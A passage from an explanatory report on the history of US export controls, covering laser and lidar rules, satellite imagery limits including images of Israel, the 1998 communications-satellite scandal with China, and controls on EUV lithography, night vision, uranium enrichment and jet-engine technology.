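By July, 120 parties had replied. Most said the proposal covered products with civilian uses and asked the department to list only items designed for the military. The department's published replies do not name the parties, but they describe the concerns of small businesses, a maker of weather equipment and universities that build scientific instruments.

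The department's second proposal, also called *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), appeared that February and listed most lasers only if their makers had specially designed them for use in another item on the Munitions List. Rangefinders kept technical limits, though looser ones. For example, a single-shot rangefinder with a wavelength above 1,064 nanometers was listed only if it could measure the distance to a standard NATO target 3 kilometers away. The target is 2.3 meters square and reflects a tenth of the light that hits it.

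Thirty-eight parties commented this time, and most thought the new line between military and civilian products was clear. The Department of State's final *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), published on October 12 and effective on December 31, kept the new approach with small changes. For example, car, biometric and 3D-imaging companies had worried about a control on systems that detect people by reflected laser light, so the department removed the reference to people.

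### A weather lidar under each version

Lidar measures distance or movement by bouncing laser light off objects. Some weather services use it to measure wind. Dust carried by the wind changes the frequency of the reflected light by 2v/λ, where v is the wind's speed toward the instrument and λ is the laser's wavelength. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometers, a wind of 10 meters per second shifts the frequency by about 13 megahertz. The instrument detects this shift by mixing the reflected light with a reference beam, a method called coherent detection.

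The May 2015 proposal would have put a coherent weather lidar for airports on the Munitions List if it resolved angles finer than 100 microradians with a carrier-to-noise ratio below 10, that is, from a weak, noisy reflection. The proposal exempted car lidars with a range of up to 200 meters, but only from one paragraph of the lidar controls, and the exemption would not have covered weather lidars.

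Under the second proposal and the final rule, the same instrument would stay off the Munitions List, because a lidar belonged there only if its maker had specially designed it for a military end user. That term included armed forces, intelligence agencies and national police. The company would need records from the time of development showing that it had civilian buyers in mind. Without them, use by an air force would be enough to put the lidar on the list unless the State Department ruled otherwise. If the company modified the instrument for the air force, only the modified version would be on the list. The maker of weather lidars told the department that this wording settled its concern.

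### What the department accepted as proof

The final rule says commenters had "asserted, to the Department's satisfaction," that civilian products met the 2015 limits. An American company could provide this evidence of commercial use by describing its own customers. The rule's discussion of lasers includes no count of foreign sellers or comparison with their products. Foreign companies may have been selling such lasers, but the department changed its policy without publicly showing that they were.

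The department did not always accept unsupported claims. One commenter asked it to limit the controls on laser target illuminators to military designs but gave no specific civilian examples, and the department refused. It also refused to limit the controls on rangefinders in this way, although the commenter called rangefinders ubiquitous.

The department preferred technical limits, which exporters can check more easily than a designer's intentions. It admitted that it could not yet find any that separated military lidars from advanced civilian ones, and that commenters had not suggested any. So two lidars with identical performance could fall under different rules because their makers designed them for different customers. A product designed for both military and civilian users stayed off the Munitions List, which gave companies a reason to plan for civilian sales from the start.

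Items that left the Munitions List moved to the Commerce list, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 12, 2016* (2016), so an exporter might still need a license. The State Department kept control of target designators, military lidars and lasers that the Pentagon was paying to develop, unless the funding document identified the work as also being for civilian use. The companion Commerce rule even tightened controls on some infrared detection technology related to night vision, according to Visual Compliance's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*.

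### What an image shows

For satellite images, the government could use a simpler measure called ground sample distance, which is the width of the square of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller distance means a sharper image. It equals the width of a detector in the camera multiplied by the satellite's altitude and divided by the camera's focal length. Two South Korean satellites carry the same camera at different altitudes. Kompsat-3 flies at 675 kilometers and records 0.7 meters per pixel. Kompsat-3A flies at 528 kilometers and records 0.55 meters per pixel, which matches the calculated value of 0.7 × 528/675.

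A car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers about 2 pixels at a resolution of 2 meters, 51 at 0.4 meters and 130 at 0.25 meters. An analyst looking at the 2-meter image may not recognize the object as a car.

Sellers also resample images, using software to divide them into smaller pixels. Kompsat-3A images are sold at 0.4 meters, according to Zerbini and Fradley's *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*. Images from the French Pléiades satellites are recorded at 0.7 meters and sold at 0.5. Resampling can make an image easier to read, but it cannot recover all the detail a sharper camera would have captured.

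### The American limits

Under a 1992 law, private American satellite operators need a Commerce Department license, issued by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A 1994 presidential directive let companies sell high-resolution images to help them compete with Russian and French sellers. The government kept the right to stop them from taking or selling certain images in a crisis, a power known as shutter control. Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, report that forecasters expected a market of $2 billion to $20 billion a year by 2000. Revenue that year was $173 million. The expectation of large civilian sales had helped loosen the rules, but the sales took much longer to arrive.

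In June 2014 the Commerce Department let DigitalGlobe, the leading American seller, offer images at 0.25 meters instead of 0.5, after the company applied for the change. The foreign companies that Zerbini and Fradley list were selling nothing finer than 0.5 meters at the time. The new limit allowed much sharper images than those companies sold, so the change looks more like a response to a license applicant about to launch a sharper satellite than an effort to match foreign sellers.

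### The 2020 imaging rule

In May 2019, NOAA proposed regulations that would have sorted satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies and others sent 27 comments, complaining that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. Several suggested sorting satellites by whether comparable images were already available. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, published on May 20, 2020, adopted that idea and sorts satellites into three tiers by who else can supply the same unprocessed data.

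| Tier | Who else supplies comparable data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources that Commerce does not license, such as foreign companies | Only the minimum the law requires, with no shutter control |
| 2 | Only American licensees | Shutter control, plus limits on photographing other spacecraft |
| 3 | Nobody | Tier 2 conditions, plus possible temporary ones |

The Defense or State Department can ask for temporary conditions on a Tier 3 satellite. These conditions normally last a year and can run for up to three. After that, only the secretary of one of those departments can request an extension. If a foreign company starts to supply the same data as a Tier 2 satellite, Commerce can move that satellite to Tier 1. The rule therefore made foreign availability the main test, although officials had treated it as outdated when they raised the computer limits.

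The rule also went further than matching foreign sellers. NOAA argued that if it loosened a limit only after foreign companies had caught up, American companies could never do better than match them. A company with a new capability could face permanent conditions under the old system, but under the new one the government has a few years to adapt its own operations, after which the conditions normally lapse.

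NOAA's best evidence of foreign supply concerned radar satellites, which can take images through clouds and at night. American licenses barred images finer than 0.5 meters, while some foreign competitors sold data at 0.24 meters. NOAA's estimate that more than 250 foreign systems had begun operating or were planned since 2006 was weaker evidence, because planned satellites do not yet supply images and some governments do not sell what their satellites record. NOAA also suggested that strict American rules had "arguably" driven some companies to set up abroad, but it did not show how many.

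*Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* said a new rule would end most operating restrictions, including limits on resolution. The Code of Federal Regulations still listed that rule as the source of the imaging regulations in August 2026.

### The limit on images of Israel

Congress treated satellite images of Israel separately. In 1994 an American company, Eyeglass, planned a ground station in Saudi Arabia that would have given the Saudi authorities detailed images of Israel. After Israeli lobbying and letters from members of Congress, the company promised in May 1995 not to cover Israel. Clinton had also declassified more than 860,000 old spy satellite photographs in February 1995, and the government began to sell them in 1996. That June an Israeli newspaper printed one that showed the Dimona nuclear reactor on its front page. The next day Senator Jon Kyl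 introduced an amendment, which, with Senator Jeff Bingaman's support, became part of the annual defense authorization act, a must-pass bill.

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment lets the government license images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. Congress thus tied the limit to what foreign sellers offered, but left officials to decide what "available" meant. In November 1996 NOAA considered 1-meter resolution acceptable, reasoning that Russian film images at 2 meters were as good as digital ones at 1 meter. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments rejected that view, and the limit became 2 meters.

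The limit stayed there for 22 years. In 2006, NOAA adopted a test of whether finer images were "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources," and promised to review the market every year. Zerbini and Fradley, archaeologists who use satellite images to find looting pits and damaged sites, could find no published results from those reviews. They showed that sharper images from the Pléiades satellites had been on sale since 2012 and covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories, and they asked for a limit of 0.5 meters.

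In October 2018, NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* kept the limit at 2 meters. It acknowledged that foreign companies were taking finer images, but said very few were for sale. Customers had to apply for them, and the terms often barred buyers from passing them on. NOAA and the archaeologists could both be right, because the archaeologists had measured which areas the satellites had covered, while NOAA was asking how easily an ordinary customer could buy the images. The law's only test, however, was whether the images were available.

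For the next review, described in *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), officials contacted 16 satellite operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel finer than 2 meters, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The officials obtained 12 samples and had each one independently analyzed twice. Measured resolution differed from the advertised figure by about 6 centimeters on average, and the sharpest sample had a resolution of 0.4 meters. Some sellers were American resellers of foreign images. The amendment did not cover them, so they could sell images of Israel at resolutions that American satellite companies could not.

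On July 21, 2020, the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) changed the limit to 0.4 meters. Of all the changes to laser and imaging limits, this one had the best published evidence of foreign supply, though the evidence was stronger for images finer than 2 meters than for 0.4 meters. The department said several sources sold 0.4-meter images but did not publish the number of sources. The sharpest sample was a processed product, and Zerbini and Fradley had found that Kompsat-3A's 0.4-meter images were processed from 0.55-meter originals and covered only 6 percent of Israel. The new limit may therefore have let American companies sell more detail than foreign cameras were recording.

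Israel feared that enemies would use the sharper images to attack sensitive sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel reportedly worried as US allows higher resolution satellite imagery*. American companies still could not sell images of Israel finer than 0.4 meters, including archived ones. Congress set that restriction by law, so it applies even to satellites in Tier 1.

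## Communications satellites: a scandal reversed a commercial victory for fifteen years

Congress limited satellite images of one small part of the world, but it was much harsher on the companies that built communications satellites, which relay television and telephone signals. Those companies won looser export rules in 1992 and again in 1996. In 1998, after a scandal over advice that two of them had given Chinese rocket engineers, Congress put all their satellites back on the Munitions List, where they stayed until 2014.

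### Cheap launches from China

In the early 1980s, government policy steered American commercial satellites onto the Space Shuttle, which left the United States with few private rockets. The shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, and a European Ariane rocket failed a few months later. Demand for satellites was rising, and China was offering launches on its Long March rockets for much less than Western companies charged. According to Lamb, American manufacturers lobbied for permission to use foreign launch services, and in September 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to Chinese launches. In exchange, Chinese officials assured the United States that they would stop selling intermediate-range missiles in the Middle East.

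This bargain tied satellites to China's missile sales from the start. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress also banned satellite exports for launch in China unless the president found a launch to be in the national interest. In *China*, a history written for Congress, Kan (2003) counts 13 such waivers by Presidents Bush and Clinton, covering 20 satellite projects. In August 1993, the government imposed sanctions over Chinese missile technology sent to Pakistan. Satellite companies lobbied against the sanctions, and their lobbyists included C. Michael Armstrong, the head of Hughes, a leading manufacturer. Clinton lifted the sanctions in November 1994, after China made new promises, and the next month he put Armstrong in charge of his Export Council.

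The companies also wanted to escape State Department licensing. The United States was the only country that treated communications satellites as munitions, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. In 1992 the Bush administration moved about half of them to the Commerce Department, but left State in charge of those with militarily useful features, such as resistance to jamming. In October 1995 a group of officials convened by State advised against moving the rest. Commerce appealed to Clinton, who approved the transfer in March 1996, and it took effect that autumn. A launch from China still required a presidential waiver.

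### Two failed launches

On January 26, 1995, a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a satellite Hughes had built for an Asian broadcasting company. Hughes thought that wind had damaged the rocket's fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite. Chinese engineers blamed the joint between the satellite and the rocket. Hughes wanted to send them its analysis so that they would fix the fairing. The Commerce Department official in charge of the license approved the request because he mistakenly thought the fairing was part of the satellite. His department consulted neither State nor Defense.

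The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had shown the Chinese serious flaws in how they calculated the stresses on a rocket. It thought the most important lessons concerned coupled loads analysis, in which engineers join a simplified mechanical model of the satellite to a model of the rocket and calculate how the two will strain each other in flight. According to a rebuttal to American accusations posted by FAS (1999), launch companies commonly use this method, and the simplified model does not reveal the satellite's design. The Defense Department, however, was worried about what the Chinese had learned about rockets.

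On February 15, 1996, a new type of Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, tipped over as it left the launch tower. It crashed into a hillside after 22 seconds and destroyed a village. China reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100.

Chinese investigators soon traced the crash to a broken wire in the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which measures the rocket's orientation. Insurers refused to cover more Chinese launches until outsiders had reviewed that finding. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, invited Wah Lim, a Loral executive, to lead the review. His committee included engineers from Loral and Hughes, as well as several Europeans.

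The committee found that the Chinese explanation didn't fit the data radioed from the rocket, according to the Cox report, a congressional study. It named two other parts of the guidance system that could be at fault and recommended testing all three, tightening quality control and adding backup components. In May 1996 a Loral engineer faxed the committee's findings to China without showing them to any American official. A Defense Department analyst learned of the fax from a trade newspaper, and the State Department ordered the companies to stop.

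The Chinese engineers ran the tests, discarded their original explanation, and found the fault in one of the two places the committee had suggested. Loral said in 1998 that the Chinese had found the cause alone and that the committee had merely agreed with them. The change of diagnosis is strong evidence against that account, though the committee may only have shortened a search the Chinese engineers would eventually have finished themselves.

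### Rockets and missiles

China had developed its first Long March rockets from ballistic missiles, and a version of its largest missile, the DF-5A, served as the booster for most of the later ones. In 1998 the CIA gave a Senate subcommittee a comparison of satellite launchers and long-range missiles across 11 kinds of technology. Six were the same, including engines, propellants and the mechanism that separates a rocket's stages. Four were similar, including guidance systems and the equipment that releases the payload. Only the warhead was generally unique to missiles.

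John Pike, who ran a space policy project at the Federation of American Scientists, stressed that a Long March rocket was longer than the missile and had a bigger nose cone, so it bent more on the way up and suffered stresses that the missile did not. A better fairing therefore might not help a missile much.

The advice mainly concerned reliability. China had about 20 of its largest missiles in the 1990s. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of them would have flown properly before the reviews and 95 percent afterward, the number of working missiles would have risen from 16 to 19. Building about four more missiles at the old reliability would have had the same effect. The missiles' accuracy and range would not have improved.

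American agencies disagreed about the effect. In 1997 a classified Defense Department report concluded that the companies had harmed national security, while CIA analysts found no cause for concern about proliferation. A joint review by several agencies in 1998 was more cautious, finding that the advice could make Chinese rockets more reliable. Its main concern was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose failures. In May 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported no evidence that American technology had reached China's deployed missiles. It thought help from other countries was probably more important, though it expected the American advice to benefit future missiles.

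China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, after three failures with American satellites in 38 months. The American advice may have contributed to this record. But insurers were pressing China to improve its methods anyway, and Lamb argues that Chinese engineers could have gotten much the same help from Europeans.

### April to October 1998

In February 1998 Clinton signed a waiver that let Loral send another satellite, Chinasat-8, to China, although the Justice Department had warned him that this could weaken any prosecution of the company over the 1996 review. In April The New York Times reported that a grand jury was investigating Loral and Hughes. Newspapers also reported that Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996, and critics suspected that Clinton had approved the waiver as a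 favor. Republicans were already investigating whether Chinese money had reached Democratic campaigns.

On May 20 the House attached several amendments to the must-pass defense authorization act. It voted 364 to 54 to ban all satellite exports to China and 414 to 7 to forbid Americans to help investigate Chinese launch failures. In June it set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate.

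The Senate had passed no such restrictions. In September negotiators from the two chambers dropped the ban but agreed to return all commercial satellites to the State Department. Clinton opposed the change, and his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, reportedly urged him to veto the bill, but Clinton signed it on October 17. His staff drafted an order that would have kept a role for Commerce in licensing, and the chairmen of six congressional committees wrote to warn him against it. The transfer took effect on March 15, 1999. Commerce could comment on applications but could not block State's decisions.

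The new law came before the Cox report, though many people associate the two. The committee approved its classified report at the end of December, more than two months after Clinton signed the act, and the public version came out the following May. It accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets as well as missile technology, which must have made the new restrictions harder to undo.

### What the companies settled

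Neither Loral nor Hughes faced criminal charges. The State Department brought civil cases against them and Lockheed Martin, and all three companies settled.

| Company | Date | Total | Conduct at issue | Position on the charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000 | $13 million | A 1994 assessment of a Chinese rocket motor | Denied them before settling |
| Loral | January 2002 | $20 million | The 1996 review | Neither admitted nor denied them |
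| Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business | March 2003 | $32 million | The 1995 and 1996 reviews, among other things | Acknowledged their seriousness and regretted not getting licenses |

The companies had to spend part of each total on their own compliance. Loral, for example, paid $14 million of its $20 million settlement to the government. The U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) called the settlement the largest by an American company under the arms export law. Hughes and Boeing faced 123 charges, according to SpaceNews.

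The settlements support the claim that the companies gave China technical help without the licenses State required. They don't show how much that help improved any missile, because the charges didn't depend on whether it had. State held that even publicly available information could count as a controlled service if an American used it to help a foreign rocket program.

Investigators found much less support for the more dramatic allegations. A Justice Department official concluded in a memo that the case of Schwartz, Loral's chairman, probably did not merit an investigation, but still wanted an outside prosecutor because the allegations involved the president. Some officials feared that Motorola had helped China build a device for releasing several satellites at once, which engineers might adapt to release several warheads. The Cox committee found that Chinese engineers had designed it themselves.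 Rumors spread that China had recovered secret encryption boards from the wreckage of Intelsat 708, but the National Security Agency saw no risk to other satellites.

Clinton's transfer of licensing to Commerce, which critics also blamed, cannot explain the Loral case. The State Department had licensed the Intelsat satellite in 1992 and 1993, and the committee sent its findings to China months before the transfer took effect. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) mistakenly puts the crash after the transfer. The Hughes case of 1995 fits the criticism better, because Commerce approved the exchange on its own and the Pentagon did not monitor the launch. But the 1996 transfer assigned launch-failure reviews to State, and the government soon began requiring Pentagon monitors for satellites that Commerce licensed. By the time Congress reversed the transfer, officials had already dealt with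 the main weaknesses that the Hughes case exposed.

### Why the companies lost

Hughes had also discussed a launch failure with Chinese engineers without a license, after a Long March rocket exploded in December 1992. State Department officials believed that the company had broken the rules, but they brought no charges, and Congress took little notice.

By 1998 Republicans controlled Congress and were looking for ways to attack Clinton. China had fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, so members of both parties saw it as a military rival, a view that also shaped the dispute over Nvidia's AI chips in 2026. The Blue Team, a self-named group of about 40 congressional aides, journalists, former intelligence officers and others, had been working to stop closer ties with China. It became a small, committed lobby for security, an interest spread across the whole public. It also had a vivid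 incident to point to and specific companies to blame.

Schwartz's donations, Armstrong's appointment and the waiver for Chinasat-8 had been signs of the industry's success, and in 1998 they became evidence against it. They might have passed unnoticed in an ordinary year, but newspapers were covering the satellite makers almost daily.

Lamb argues that impeachment made it politically impossible for Clinton to resist. Impeachment probably mattered in the autumn, when the House was preparing for it and a veto would have held up the whole defense bill. But the House had voted for a complete ban in May, before it received the prosecutor's report on Clinton, and by far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. His weakness may have mattered more in the Senate, where the industry had a better chance of stopping the change.

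A security scandal doesn't always lead to strict controls. Congress let the computer limits keep rising after American machines reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Computer makers had many more customers outside China and Russia, and they depended less on defense contracts than the satellite makers' parent companies did. Congress also did not restore the encryption controls after the September 11 attacks, which were a far greater shock than a rocket crash. By then almost every business relied on encryption, and no company was accused of helping the attackers.

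### What the restriction cost

The State Department applied the new law broadly. It treated satellite parts as well as whole satellites as munitions, and it required foreign operators to sign agreements covering American satellites that had been in orbit for years. In 1999 the government refused export licenses for a Hughes satellite that was to launch from China and for Loral's Chinasat-8.

The industry soon blamed these rules for a loss of business. The Satellite Industry Association said that, of the large communications satellite orders won by American and European companies, the American share fell from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000. But 1997 was a peak year, and American companies won only 19 orders that year and 13 in 2000. At their 1997 share, they would have won about 22 orders in 2000, nine more than they did.

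Other figures have similar problems. One study that Lamb cites found that the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. The law took effect in March 1999, so it can hardly have caused most of that drop. A 2007 study by the Air Force Research Laboratory, with help from the Commerce Department, found that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005.

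Hoffner points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue of 1996–1998 therefore came from satellites that customers had ordered in the early 1990s, when State still licensed most of them. The share also recovered without any change in the law, reaching 69 percent in 2013. American companies might have done even better under Commerce, however, so the recovery doesn't show that the rules were harmless.

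The telecommunications crash complicates the comparison. The number of commercial satellites launched worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. A worldwide slump more easily explains a fall in American sales than a fall in American market share, but this one hit American customers especially hard. The satellite telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large network. Several European governments also supported their own space industries, partly for security reasons, and had reason to do so whatever the American rules were.

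Companies surveyed for the 2007 study reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of export licensing, equal to about 17 percent of American foreign sales but only 1 percent of total American space revenue. These were the companies' own estimates, and the companies had an interest in looser rules, but the figures suggest a moderate loss that fell mainly on exporters. Lamb also describes a harm to security. By 2005, American military satellites depended on foreign suppliers for some components, which he attributes partly to the controls.

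### Satellites without American parts

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing a satellite in 2002 as "ITAR-free", meaning it contained no parts covered by the State Department's munitions rules. Its main attraction was that customers could launch it from China without American approval. The first one flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

Officials and executives who wanted looser rules often cited these satellites. Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in 2010 that European manufacturers were using American controls as a selling point. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, 223 companies, about a fifth of those answering the question, said the rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products. Slightly more said foreign buyers had avoided American parts.

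The ITAR-free satellites were less successful than the argument. By 2013 their manufacturer, then called Thales Alenia Space, had given up the line. State Department investigators also found that its most profitable model had always contained American parts, which suppliers such as the New York company Aeroflex had sold without the necessary licenses. European satellite makers found it much harder to do without American components than foreign encryption companies had, so foreign competition did less to undermine this restriction.

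### The return to Commerce

Congress had moved the satellites by law, so a president could not move them back alone. A bill to do so appeared in May 2000 but did not pass. George W. Bush campaigned that year on "higher walls around fewer items", but several members of the Blue Team joined his administration, and it did not change the satellite rules.

The Obama administration's review of export controls, which began in 2009, gave the industry another chance. In the defense authorization act for 2013, Congress allowed the satellites to be removed from the Munitions List, and the change took effect in November 2014. Hoffner doubts that ITAR-free satellites were the reason for the change, since hardly any were still on sale. He thinks falling government spending on space and record commercial revenue gave officials a stronger reason to help the industry. The political risk had also fallen by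 then, because the reformers no longer asked for access to China.

Mike Gold, an executive at the space company Bigelow Aerospace, had said in 2010 that reformers would have to "completely take China off the table", and they did. The Commerce Department's new category for satellites kept the embargo on China and several other countries. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said in 2016 that Congress had insisted on this. The embargo covered American parts of any importance, even inside a foreign satellite.

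The satellite makers regained easier sales to most of the world, but not access to the cheap Chinese launches that had drawn them to China in 1988. The embargo was still in force in 2020, so an operator who wanted to launch from China needed a satellite with no American parts.

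## Export restrictions that survived strong commercial opposition

Companies have failed to end several restrictions on valuable products, including the bar on launching American satellites from China. Four of the most important others cover advanced chipmaking machines, night vision, uranium enrichment and the hottest parts of jet engines. By contrast, the American sanctions of 1982 on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline collapsed within a year.

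### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The width of the finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

width = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the printing process and is about 0.3 in good factories. The best of the older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometers and a film of water under the lens, a method called immersion, which raises NA to 1.35. They can print lines about 43 nanometers wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometers. A chipmaker can get finer lines from a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass adds cost and errors.

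The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which cost €160 million to €180 million each, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to send one to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials first tried to find a way to block the sale themselves but could not, because American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value. They then held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials, ending at the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government let the license lapse, and in 2026 ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China.

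ASML kept selling DUV machines to China. In 2024, according to heise online, China accounted for 41 percent of the company's machine sales, or about €8.9 billion. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives the Chinese share for 2025 as 33 percent, the largest of any region. If that is also a share of machine sales, which totaled €24.5 billion according to ASML's *Financial performance*, it was worth about €8.1 billion.

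The Netherlands began to require licenses for the more advanced immersion machines in 2023. In September 2024 it also took over from Washington the licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). These rules did not ban sales outright, and by early 2026 Chinese factories had obtained about 343 immersion machines, according to a think tank estimate cited in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*. ASML expected China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, which would still be about €8.8 billion of the €44 billion or more it forecast.

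These sales help explain why the EUV restriction has been politically bearable. If Chinese companies bought ten EUV machines a year, ASML would gain about €1.7 billion, roughly a fifth of what it already earns in China. Fighting the American government for those sales would put its existing Chinese business at risk. By October 2026 ASML was publicly objecting mainly to proposed limits on DUV machines, which its finance chief said would help Chinese competitors advance faster, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

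Chinese companies have obtained part of what the refusal was meant to deny them. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone whose main chip the Chinese company SMIC had made with DUV machines and repeated exposures. The chip was a few years behind the best ones made elsewhere. Chinese companies are also trying to build EUV machines. Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* relays a report that former ASML engineers led work on a Chinese prototype that was finished by December 2025, but as of late 2026 no Chinese chipmaker was known to be producing chips with EUV.

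### Night vision

The better image intensifier tubes, which let soldiers see by starlight, remain on the Munitions List, though American hunters and pilots can buy them at home. In a tube, incoming light knocks electrons out of a coated surface, a thin glass plate full of tiny channels multiplies them, and they strike a screen that glows. American officials have decided which tubes foreigners may buy partly by a figure of merit, the tube's resolution multiplied by its signal-to-noise ratio. A tube that resolves 64 line pairs per millimeter with a ratio of 25 scores 1,600.

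American makers of night-vision equipment sell mainly to their own armed forces, so they have less reason to fight the restrictions, as was true of the satellite makers' parent companies. In March 2007 one of them, ITT, the Army's leading supplier, pleaded guilty to sending technical data on night-vision equipment abroad without licenses, including to China and Singapore, where it was looking for cheaper components. It agreed to penalties of $100 million, half of which it could spend on developing better night vision for the government.

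Thermal cameras, which detect heat instead of amplifying light, have a much larger civilian market because firefighters, electricians and builders all use them. Western governments eased the conflict by exempting cameras that take nine or fewer pictures a second from the main control. At nine pictures a second, a truck moving at 50 kilometers an hour travels 1.5 meters between pictures, compared with less than half a meter at thirty. The delay makes it hard to aim at the truck but matters little to an electrician looking for an overheated fuse. In 2009 the Commerce Department also dropped its license requirement for many faster cameras going to 36 countries, most of them allies.

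Chinese manufacturers have since become large exporters of thermal cameras, and Russia and China both make image intensifiers. It is doubtful that the controls still keep good thermal imaging from a hostile army, but they probably work better for the best intensifier tubes, which few factories can make. France also protects its own producer. In 2020 it stopped the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, the main European maker of tubes.

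### Uranium enrichment and reprocessing

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent. The same machines can produce either. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. To turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f) units, with V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

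where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 193 units. Reaching it by way of reactor fuel takes 24 kilograms of 4 percent uranium, and making that fuel uses up 128 of the 193 units. A country that enriches its own fuel has therefore done two-thirds of the work for a bomb while staying within its promises. Reprocessing raises a similar problem, because it extracts plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb, from spent reactor fuel.

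In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The deal was worth an estimated $4 billion or more. Kraftwerk Union, a Siemens subsidiary, would supply the reactors. Its American competitor Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first reactor but could not offer enrichment, because the US government would not let American companies export it. Critics in Congress accused the Germans of using dangerous technology to win reactor orders.

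The Carter administration pressed West Germany in early 1977 to cancel its sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused. But that June his government announced that it would approve no more exports of reprocessing plants. France had made the same announcement six months earlier, and it also gave up sales of such plants to South Korea and Pakistan under American pressure. The main exporters had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which met in London, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2011 the group added conditions, including that the buyer belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

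The exporters thus kept the sale to Brazil but failed to prevent restrictions on future sales. Brazil gained little from the deal. It finished only one of the German reactors, and the German enrichment method never worked on an industrial scale. The Brazilian navy developed centrifuges separately, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium.

Suppliers could keep much of their business by selling enriched fuel instead of the plants that make it. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, also supplies centrifuges for plants in the United States and France on terms that keep the design from the operators. The controls have not stopped every transfer. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, and his network later sold them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The export guidelines remained in place at the end of 2025, but the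 United States had begun to make exceptions. That November it said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which American policy had long opposed.

### The hot section of jet engines

A jet engine's hot section consists of its combustion chamber and the turbine just behind it. Hotter gas gives an engine more thrust, and in modern engines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal of metal, cool it with air through internal channels, and coat it with ceramic. A competitor can buy an engine and cut up a blade, but would learn little about how to make thousands more without defects. The Commerce Department has required a license to share this know-how with almost every country, including close allies.

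In 1972, General Electric (GE) wanted to develop an airliner engine with the French company Snecma, using the core of GE's B-1 bomber engine. The Nixon administration refused the export license, partly because taxpayers had paid for the core. It gave way in 1973, after Nixon met the French president, Georges Pompidou, on the condition that GE build the core in the United States and ship it to France as a sealed unit. The resulting engine, the CFM56, went on to power the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320, and the partners have built more than 30,000.

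Since then the companies have had little reason to fight the restriction on hot-section know-how, because they earn their money from engines and repairs, and a customer who learned to make turbine blades would soon become a rival. They do object when governments block sales of the engines themselves. In May 2025 the United States suspended licenses to export engines for China's C919 airliner, then restored them by early July as part of a trade truce. The know-how restriction is therefore a weak example of a control that survived strong commercial opposition.

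### The Siberian pipeline
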